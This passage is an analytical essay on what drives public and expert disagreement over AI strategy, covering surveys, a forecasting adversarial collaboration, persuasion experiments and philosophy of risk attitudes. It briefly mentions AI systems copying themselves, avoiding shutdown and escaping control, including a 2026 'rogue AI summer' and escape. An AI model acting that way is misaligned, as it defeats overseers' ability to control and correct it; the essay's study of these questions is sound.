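Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans, whether it enters the model first or last. It added 18 percentage points of explained variance for slowing AI and 26 for bans even though it was entered last, which is the least favourable position. The published correlations show roughly what would happen if it were entered first. Perceived risk correlates at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, so by itself it would explain 36 and 41 per cent of the variance, and everything else in the model would add only 10 and 5 points.

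O'Shaughnessy and colleagues instead started with a full model and removed the paths from one group of predictors at a time.

| Model | Variance explained: careful management | Variance explained: government regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 24% | 20% |
| Without the four cultural measures | 9% | 8% |
| Without perceived benefit | 22% | 19% |

The measures closest to traits add far more to predictions of people's preferences on government regulation than their beliefs about AI's benefits do. Removing individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and techno-scepticism lowers predictive power by 12 points, while removing beliefs about AI's benefits lowers it by 1.

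The results conflict mainly because the surveys measured different beliefs. People who think AI is dangerous have an obvious reason to want it restricted. Thinking that AI is beneficial doesn't clearly favour either side, since a person who expects it to cure diseases might want strict rules so that hospitals can rely on it, and a person who thinks it is useless might see nothing worth regulating. If O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had asked how dangerous AI is, beliefs would probably have predicted preferences much better in their model.

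The studies also measured different traits. Bullock and colleagues did not measure personality, and their only indicator of worldview was political orientation. Trust in chatbots and AI companies is too close to the subject to count as temperament. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured worldview properly, but one of their techno-sceptical statements was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", which another survey could easily have classed as perceived risk. Some of the 12 points may therefore reflect a belief about danger, and removing only techno-scepticism would help to show how many.

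The outcomes also differ. People asked about government regulation can draw on their general views of government, whereas people asked about banning advanced AI have to think about what the AI might do. Worldview could well matter more for the first question and perceived risk for the second.

### How far to trust the figures

Perceived risk may predict policy preferences well partly because it is almost the same thing as those preferences. It correlates with support for bans at 0.64, as strongly as support for slowing AI does. Answers about risk and about bans may both partly express a dislike of AI.

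The question format may also have strengthened the correlation. All four statements about risk described AI as harmful, and all three statements about bans supported a ban, so a habit of agreeing with statements would raise both scores. The scale for slowing AI partly guards against this by including a statement against regulation, and its correlation with perceived risk was slightly lower. Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single factor could account for most of the variation in their key variables. It accounted for 37 per cent, below the usual warning level of 50, but they describe the check as only suggestive.

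Perceived risk also had the advantage of being measured more reliably than trust in government, with an alpha of 0.88 compared with 0.64. But poor measurement can't fully explain the difference in results, because trust in AI had an alpha of 0.90 and its coefficient for slowing AI still fell by half, from −0.37 to −0.18, once perceived risk entered the model.

When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed perceived benefit from their model, the variance explained in support for *using* AI rose from 47 to 77 per cent, which can't happen when a predictor is removed from an ordinary regression. Their path model estimates all the relationships at once, along with the measurement error in each scale, and it reproduced the pattern for that question poorly. The figures for regulation are more plausible, but they come from the same model, so the gap between 12 points and 1 is more believable than either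 exact number.

Neither survey provides much evidence about personality, but the New Zealand results suggest that it would add very little predictive power. A person's view of how dangerous AI is should therefore be the better guide to whether they favour slowing it, and their politics the better guide to whether they trust the government to regulate it.

A better comparison would measure probability estimates, traits and strategy preferences in the same people. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) collected most of these data. It asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to judge the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms from AI. It also asked whether AI progress should be paused, slowed, maintained or accelerated, and whether companies, governments or international institutions should manage the risks. Researchers could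 easily add a caution scale to a survey like this. About 160 respondents would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 3 points that the trait added in the invented example, so 400 voters would be more than enough, but 120 experts would be too few.

### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree about AI because they have seen different evidence, sharing that evidence should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested this in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI and asked them to find out why they disagreed. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a test they both accept. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) describes the project.

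Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The eleven concerned participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent on the project | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
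| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping events | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(All the forecasts are medians. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. "Severe harm" includes extinction, a major fall in population, and very low well-being.)

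The estimates barely moved, and many participants who did change theirs said the project's arguments weren't the reason. The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the institute expected the answer to one of its top cruxes to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents.

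The figure doesn't support attributing the other 95 per cent to temperament. As the institute points out, if a single question were likely to bring two people together, they would probably disagree less already. A question about 2030 also leaves out most of what the groups disagreed about. They had nearly the same expectations of powerful AI, and similar ones about the next thousand years. They differed in their beliefs about how quickly AI would take over from people after that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

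Even when calm and reasonable people see the same evidence, their estimates can move further apart. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a worried specialist who puts it at 25 per cent agree that an alarming test result is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If the result appears, both should multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 1 per cent and the specialist's to about 77 per cent, so the gap grows from 25 points to 76. To reach the specialist's original 25 per cent, the sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one.

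The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the idea that the participants were lazy, poorly chosen or unable to understand each other, since they each put in 25 to 100 hours and could summarise the opposing arguments well. However, a reader of the institute's summary replied that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's main point, that survival requires many things to go right. Different expectations about the longer term explained a good deal more of the disagreement than those about the years before 2030, which explained little.

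The last explanation was a difference of worldview, in the loose sense of general assumptions about how things happen. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. Rob Bensinger's commenter saw a similar divide among AI researchers.

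A taste for theory could well be a trait. But another reader of the summary suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. A sceptic can point to the historical record. The institute sensibly proposes testing whether the same people rely on long theoretical arguments in debates unrelated to AI.

The project measured forecasts, so its evidence about temperament is only anecdotal. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails, which made the institute wonder whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience. Both ideas may be right, but most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and earning that title takes diligence with forecasting questions, so their conscientiousness may have more to do with how the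 institute found them than with their doubts about AI.

One of the more informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. This suggests that participants gave considerable weight to their peers' views, perhaps because they had good reason to respect their colleagues' judgement.

The forecasts also don't show which strategy anyone preferred. Many of the sceptics considered their estimates of existential risk worryingly high, even though those estimates were a tiny fraction of the other group's. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent could reasonably support safety rules that someone who puts it at 20 per cent considers far too weak, and the two might even agree on a short pause.

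### Changing the belief

Experiments that give randomly chosen people a new argument about the danger avoid many of these problems. The people who get the argument and those who don't are equally anxious, cautious and egalitarian on average, so these traits can't explain a difference between the two groups.

Suppose an argument raises people's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and their support for a pause by 3 points on a 100-point scale. If the argument affects support only by changing the estimate, each extra percentage point adds 0.3 points of support. Now suppose that, among people who never saw the argument, those whose estimates are 10 percentage points higher are 8 points more supportive. Only 3 of those 8 points would come from the estimate. The other 5 would come from something that tends to go with high estimates, such as an anxious temperament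 or a community that encourages both high estimates and support for a pause.

The calculation fails if the argument affects preferences other than through beliefs. A film about machines killing people, for example, might frighten viewers into supporting a pause without changing their beliefs. Researchers therefore need to measure beliefs as well as preferences, and dry arguments work better than dramatic ones.

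*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides the clearest recent evidence that beliefs about AI catastrophe can change. At a Harvard event in March 2026, the audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and then a longer conversation in which a Harvard physicist raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average risk estimate rose by 6 points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and the rest did not change them.

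The change depended heavily on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates. So an hour of argument could noticeably change a newcomer's view of the danger, which is hard to explain if such views simply express a fixed temperament.

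However, the study had no control group, and Soares co-wrote it about his own talk. Some people may have felt they ought to report a higher number afterward. About 180 people attended, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to fill in the second survey.

The event also provides little evidence about strategy preferences. The closest question asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. But that wording comes from a 2023 statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. All three companies kept building more powerful models, so agreeing with the statement is compatible with supporting a lab-led plan.

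The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, used a better outcome measure in one of its studies. It asked Americans what they thought of a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4, before and after showing them media items about AI risk. But people who answer the same question twice may adjust their second answer to please the researchers or to look consistent. Kahan's team avoided this problem in the nanotechnology experiment by using separate groups.

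UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a randomised experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang about jobs rather than catastrophe. They assigned 2,440 American adults either to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The shorter timelines made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets.

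This could mean that beliefs have little effect on policy preferences, but it could equally mean that the forecasts changed people's beliefs too little to show an effect. With four groups of about 610 people each, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups. Even if each standard deviation of worry raised support for safety nets by half a standard deviation, a forecast would have had to raise worry by about 0.32 standard deviations, much more than a slight increase, to produce a difference that large.

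Other experiments are relevant to this question but don't answer it. The University of Zurich reports results from Hoes and Gilardi's large experiments on which dangers people worry about, but not on which policies they support. Field's reading experiment measured opinions about AI safety, but not support for a policy. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, is more promising because it randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions, then measures both their expectations and their support for regulating AI. Those expectations are mainly about jobs and income, though, so the experiment will be more informative about the economics of AI than about catastrophe.

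Believing that AI could cause extinction may also motivate people less than other beliefs about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which were most likely to mobilise them. Messages about threats to jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If this holds more generally, doubling people's estimates of the chance of extinction could change little about what they want done, while a message about their children's schooling could change a good deal. But willingness to act isn't the same as preferring a strategy, since a person could favour a pause and never write to a politician about it.

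On balance, the experiments show that people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe can change fairly easily, at least among newcomers who came to hear the case. They haven't yet shown that such a change affects which strategy a person prefers. Some effect seems likely, but its size is unknown.

### Leaders who changed position in 2026

Reactions to the hacking incident in the summer of 2026 offer a different kind of test. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for more restraint afterwards. They still supported a lab-led plan, but moved towards a slower pace.

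Their temperaments presumably hadn't changed much in a few months. A stable trait can't by itself explain why a person changes position, so the likely cause is what the incidents revealed about AI.

Traits may still be important, because a cause of change over time needn't be a cause of differences between people. Genes, for example, account for most of the differences in height among well-fed people of the same generation, while better food explains why they are taller than their great-grandparents. Similarly, if everyone's support for a pause rose by 10 points after the summer, caution would have the same correlation with support as before and would explain the same 16 per cent of the variance, even though it did not contribute to the rise.

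Temperament may also affect who changes their position. A cautious executive might call for a delay after one serious incident, while a bolder one might wait for three. President Trump heard about the same events and continued to oppose a slowdown. That could reflect a different temperament, but he also has a different job, different advisers and a strong interest in competing with China. Comparing a few famous people can't separate these explanations, particularly when nobody has measured their temperaments with a questionnaire.

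It isn't certain that the leaders' beliefs about the danger changed either. Amodei had already put the chance of things going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, so he took the risk seriously before the incidents. They may instead have convinced him that trouble would come sooner than he expected, or that governments and rival companies were now willing to accept limits. A company that slows down alone loses ground, so an executive who has favoured restraint for years might call for it only once others seem ready to join. His public position would then have changed because he saw other people differently, even though his view of AI stayed the same.

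Commercial motives are harder to rule out. After a serious accident, a company might propose moderate limits to head off lawsuits or stricter laws and to reassure customers. It could do so even if its leaders' private beliefs and preferences had not changed.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness of extinction risk from AI has been rising faster than in the previous two years. It suggests that faster AI progress and the "rogue AI summer" may be responsible, but notes that there are too few surveys to be sure of the trend. The group's earlier studies found that people who are aware of the risk often support strong measures such as a government-mandated pause. Some people who are unaware of it also support such measures, so it is hard to know how much support greater awareness would add.

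Altman says he favours limits despite his love of acceleration, which is probably the most direct evidence that a leader's beliefs outweighed his temperament. But an executive who wants people to take his warning seriously has good reason to say he came to it reluctantly, and we would need a measure of Altman's attitudes from before the summer to know how far they had changed.

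## What a psychological explanation shows about an argument

Many people would find Altman's reluctant support for limits more persuasive than the same view from a lifelong worrier, whose view they might attribute to anxiety. They could just as easily attribute an accelerationist's case to an optimistic temperament, and a lab employee's to a trusting one. Even if all these explanations were true, they wouldn't obviously weaken any of the three positions.

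### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief only by how it arose. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2021) gives an example. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that tobacco smoke harms bystanders, and when Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry pointed out where the idea came from. The industry's argument fails because there is plenty of independent evidence that smoke harms bystanders.

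Klement (2002) points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that the mistake can also work in a belief's favour. Suppose a politician takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as losing campaign funds over it wouldn't make it right. Altman's reluctance may likewise suggest that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that limits are wise.

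A belief's origin is sometimes evidence of whether it is true. Klement notes that if someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight, their belief that it is there is very probably true. It is harder to show from a belief's origin that it is false. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is still right half the time, so learning that a belief came from an unreliable source usually doesn't show that it is false. The source would have to be wrong more often than right, like a teenager who believes the opposite of whatever his parents believe.

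"You only want a pause because you're anxious" could be true without counting against a pause. The case that Scher and colleagues make for a treaty doesn't depend on whether they are anxious. But people in this debate also rely on their own estimates of the risk, and a trait such as anxiety could push those estimates in a predictable direction.

### Would you have believed otherwise?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, essentially on a whim. He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of how the world is, while Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he held his view, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford, and he found this disturbing.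 A student who joined an AI safety group instead of a start-up club because it met on an evening they had free might have the same worry about their views on AI.

White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with a harmless case, in which he believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief, whereas Cohen's choice of university could cause Cohen's belief but not justify it.

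Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reports White's view that Cohen should be troubled by the fact that equally able people disagree with him, and that Oxford's influence on him gives him no further reason for doubt. If White is right, learning that temperament affects opinions about AI gives nobody a new reason for doubt, since everyone already knew that intelligent people disagree about AI.

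Vavova thinks the worry is about error, and that disagreement is only one sign of it. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a video, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw hidden images that made them misread the data, but won't say which half you were in. You now have good reason to be less confident, even if you have never met anyone who disagrees. Similarly, if everyone at an AI company were an optimist by temperament, they might all agree and all underestimate the danger.

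White and Vavova also differ over what people may take for granted when they worry about their own reliability. White rejects the rule that people need independent assurance that they are reliable before they can keep a belief, because it leads to doubt about nearly everything. He concludes that people may sometimes use their own reasoning to judge that it is reliable. Vavova replies that this would excuse a participant who said, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it does, so luckily I wasn't affected."

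Her own rule is less demanding. People should become less sure of a belief, or otherwise revise it, to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. They don't have to prove that they are reliable, so the rule doesn't lead to general scepticism. It is also more useful than White's view in disputes about AI, because it specifies what evidence to look for.

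### The same test for all three positions

Under Vavova's rule, an anxious supporter of a pause can't argue that her anxiety happened to lead her to the right view because AI really is dangerous. She has to look at something other than AI, such as whether anxious people overestimate dangers whose frequency is known. An optimistic accelerationist should ask whether optimists underestimate those dangers. Someone who favours a lab-led plan should ask whether trusting people, or people who own shares in a company, misjudge how companies behave.

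The right correction may be modest. A supporter of a pause might put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and think there is an even chance that anxiety has doubled her estimate. She would then average 20 and 10 and arrive at 15 per cent. An accelerationist at 2 per cent, who sees an even chance that cheerfulness has halved his estimate, would move to 3. Both have taken the criticism seriously, but their estimates still differ by 12 percentage points.

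Most people have little reason to think their personality had much influence on their views of AI. Neuroticism explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in Polish attitudes to AI, so someone who learns that she is neurotic has learned very little about where her opinion came from.

A person's community is a better reason for doubt. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, so he had no independent reason to think the mistake was Harvard's. A member of an AI safety forum who respects a lab's researchers as much as the forum's members is in a similar position, and so are those researchers if they respect the forum.

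Either side could answer this worry with independent evidence that the other side is more prone to error. In Vavova's example, if Harvard's leading philosopher had been charismatic and Oxford's dull, Cohen could reasonably have suspected that Harvard's students, rather than Oxford's, had been carried away. Critics of the labs might point to money as a similar influence, and critics of the safety community might point to its few admired thought leaders.

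Some philosophers think people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, because they can reasonably have different standards. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project wanted demonstrations, while the concerned participants were readier to trust long theoretical arguments. If both standards are reasonable, perhaps neither group made a mistake. Vavova answers that people can still violate their own standards. A sceptic who demands demonstrations of danger but accepts a purely theoretical argument that a treaty would lead to tyranny needs to justify the difference. So does a worried specialist who trusts theory about AI but not about economics.

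### Distorted beliefs and expressed values

If caution makes someone put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent when the evidence supports 10, she has made a mistake and would presumably want to know. If caution instead makes her unwilling to accept a 10 per cent chance, she hasn't got any fact wrong. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether she could openly offer the trait as a reason. She could sensibly say that she would rather wait because she is cautious, but not that catastrophe is more likely because she is cautious.

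A worldview can shape both a person's values and their estimate of the danger. An individualist may oppose a government-enforced pause because she values freedom, and also underestimate the danger from AI. An egalitarian may object to the power a lab-led plan gives a few companies, and also overestimate the danger. Correcting either person's estimate of the danger would not change their values.

Values can be criticized too. Ignoring future generations may be morally wrong, but a critic has to show why, and describing the personality of someone who ignores them doesn't do that.

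### Same beliefs, different choices

Attitude to risk is harder to classify. In orthodox decision theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility, or expected value to the person choosing. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational choice also depends on how much weight the person gives to better and worse possibilities.

In Buchak's example, a man can take a dull, stable job worth 4 to him or join a start-up. The start-up is worth 1 if it fails (a 20 per cent chance), 4 if it does moderately well (50 per cent), 6 if it does very well (29 per cent) and 7 if it is a spectacular success (1 per cent). Buchak treats the start-up's values as steps. If the man joins, he is sure of at least 1, has an 80 per cent chance of getting at least 3 more, and so on. A risk function then converts the probability of each step into a weight. The function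 for a person who avoids risk might square the probabilities, while the function for one who likes risk might take their square roots.

| Step in value | Probability of getting it | Weight if squared | Weight if square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 more | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2 more | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 1 more | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| **Value of the start-up** | **4.01** | **3.10** | **4.88** |

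A cautious person takes a stable job and a bold person joins a start-up, although they agree on how likely and how good each outcome would be. According to Buchak, both are rational.

The same can happen with AI. In the earlier invented example of ambiguity aversion, continuing is worth 100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in disaster, and a pause is worth a certain 30. If the chance of disaster is exactly 5 per cent, someone who maximises expected utility values continuing at 45 and continues. Someone who squares the probabilities starts from −1,000 and gives the 1,100 points gained by avoiding disaster a weight of 0.95², or about 0.90. She values continuing at about −7, so she prefers the pause.

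Her caution doesn't always favour a pause. If the pause also had a 5 per cent chance of ending at −1,000, perhaps because a rival kept working in secret, and a 95 per cent chance of being worth 80, she would value it at about −25 and choose to continue.

### The orthodox objection

The usual argument against Buchak's theory concerns a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the puzzle, a lottery has 100 tickets, and a player chooses between options A and B, then between options C and D.

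| Bet | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B, which guarantees a million dollars, to A, but they also prefer C to D. Buchak's theory allows this combination, unlike expected utility theory. Under expected utility theory, tickets 1–89 shouldn't affect either choice, because they pay the same in A as in B and the same in C as in D. On the remaining tickets, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D.

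Critics add that such preferences can lead people to waste money. Suppose a player plans to take B but learns before choosing that her ticket is between 90 and 100. She may now value the guarantee less and prefer A. If she foresees this, she might pay a fee beforehand to lock in B, which she could have had free by sticking to her plan. Buchak argues that no objection of this kind shows that her cautious agents are irrational. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, raise a different problem, which is that her model favours risk when the Allais bets are described more fully in one natural way.

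The outcome of this debate matters less for AI than it might seem. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) explains that expected utility theory can also accommodate caution if utility reflects a person's attitude to risk as well as how much she values each outcome. Bostrom's γ can represent that attitude. An orthodox theorist could then say that the two people in the AI example have different utilities, and that each is right to choose as they do. Only theorists who insist that utility measures value alone would have to call one of them irrational.

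### Whose caution should count?

A decision to build or halt superintelligence binds everyone, unlike a choice between two jobs, where the risk falls mostly on the person choosing. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* discusses how someone should choose for a single patient. One treatment would certainly shorten the patient's life by 2 years, while the other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18. The average loss is smaller with the second (1.8 years), but a cautious patient might prefer the first. The person choosing could use any rational attitude to risk, including her own, follow one required attitude, such as neutrality, or defer to the patient's.

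Buchak (2017) argues in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that we should defer to the patient's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude within reason. She has since extended this to choices that mainly affect future people, whose attitudes nobody can know. She suggests that giving the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution.

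That limit makes less difference in the AI example than one might expect. If the pause is worth a guaranteed 30, someone who maximises expected utility should prefer it once the chance of disaster exceeds 6.4 per cent. Squaring the probabilities lowers the threshold to 3.2 per cent, and a similar risk function at Buchak's limit lowers it to about 2.5 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12 per cent and the concerned group with 20 per cent, so in this example a typical member of either group would make the same choice under all three thresholds. The question of whose caution should count matters mainly for people whose estimates are somewhere in between.

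Caution on behalf of future people can also count against human survival, which is a gamble because the future could go terribly. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) discusses a simplified model by Richard Pettigrew in which someone who wants the greatest total welfare and must be highly cautious should prefer voluntary human extinction. Pettigrew thinks this result casts doubt on setting priorities by accepting whatever such theories imply.

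Mogensen himself objects that there is no acceptable way to combine many people's attitudes to risk in such choices. Two people might both have the usual preferences in the Allais lottery. One policy gives the first person B and the second person C. Another gives the first A and the second D, so each gets an option they like less. Yet whichever ticket comes up, both policies hand out the same pair of prizes, though sometimes to different people. Respecting each person's attitude to risk means choosing the first policy, even though its overall result is never better. This method fails completely when a choice affects who will exist, as decisions about superintelligence do, because a person who exists only in some outcomes has no expected welfare to compare.

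This is a problem for all three strategies. A pause holds back people who would rather gamble, including some who are seriously ill, acceleration exposes people to a gamble they would refuse, and a lab-led plan lets a few executives decide how much risk everyone runs. The executives may sincerely try to choose as others would, but a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu found that the choices people made for others were relatively unrelated to their predictions of what those others would choose. Tobey Scharding has proposed using the population's average attitude to risk, which would at least stop any small group from imposing its own. Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens between people. If so, deciding how much risk a society should take also requires asking who would gain and who would lose.

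### What disputants can do

Learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief can be worrying without being a good enough reason to give up the belief. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi calls these "gray cases" and argues that people can still have a practical reason to act on the worry.

People arguing about AI could write down in advance what evidence would change their estimates, and by how much. A supporter of a pause might say that five years without a serious loss of control would lower her estimate from 20 per cent to 5, and an accelerationist might say that another escape like the one in 2026 would raise his from 2 per cent to 10. Temperament could still affect the numbers they choose, but they would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. This may not bring them much closer together, since even the best cruxes in the institute's adversarial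 collaboration were expected to close little of the gap.

They could also hear the opposing case from someone who shares their worldview. A libertarian might listen to another libertarian argue that superintelligence would give one government power over everyone, and an egalitarian might listen to another egalitarian argue that cheap AI doctors would help the poor most. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues' nanotechnology experiments suggest this could work, since people tended to believe sources who seemed to share their values. But a like-minded speaker can also make a bad argument persuasive. And the experiments measured beliefs about a technology, while someone might accept a new fact about AI without changing the strategy she prefers.

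Stating probabilities before discussing policies might stop people from choosing a number to fit the conclusion they want. Like the reversal test, it makes them explain an apparent inconsistency. Someone who accepts the values in the AI example, estimates the risk at 3 per cent and still wants a pause must be unusually risk-averse or have another reason for wanting the pause. Her opponents could then discuss that reason with her instead of arguing about the 3 per cent.

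Researchers could test this by asking people for their estimates twice, a month apart, and having half of them choose a policy right before the second estimate. If choosing a policy affects estimates, pause supporters' estimates should rise more in that half than in the other, and accelerationists' estimates should fall more.
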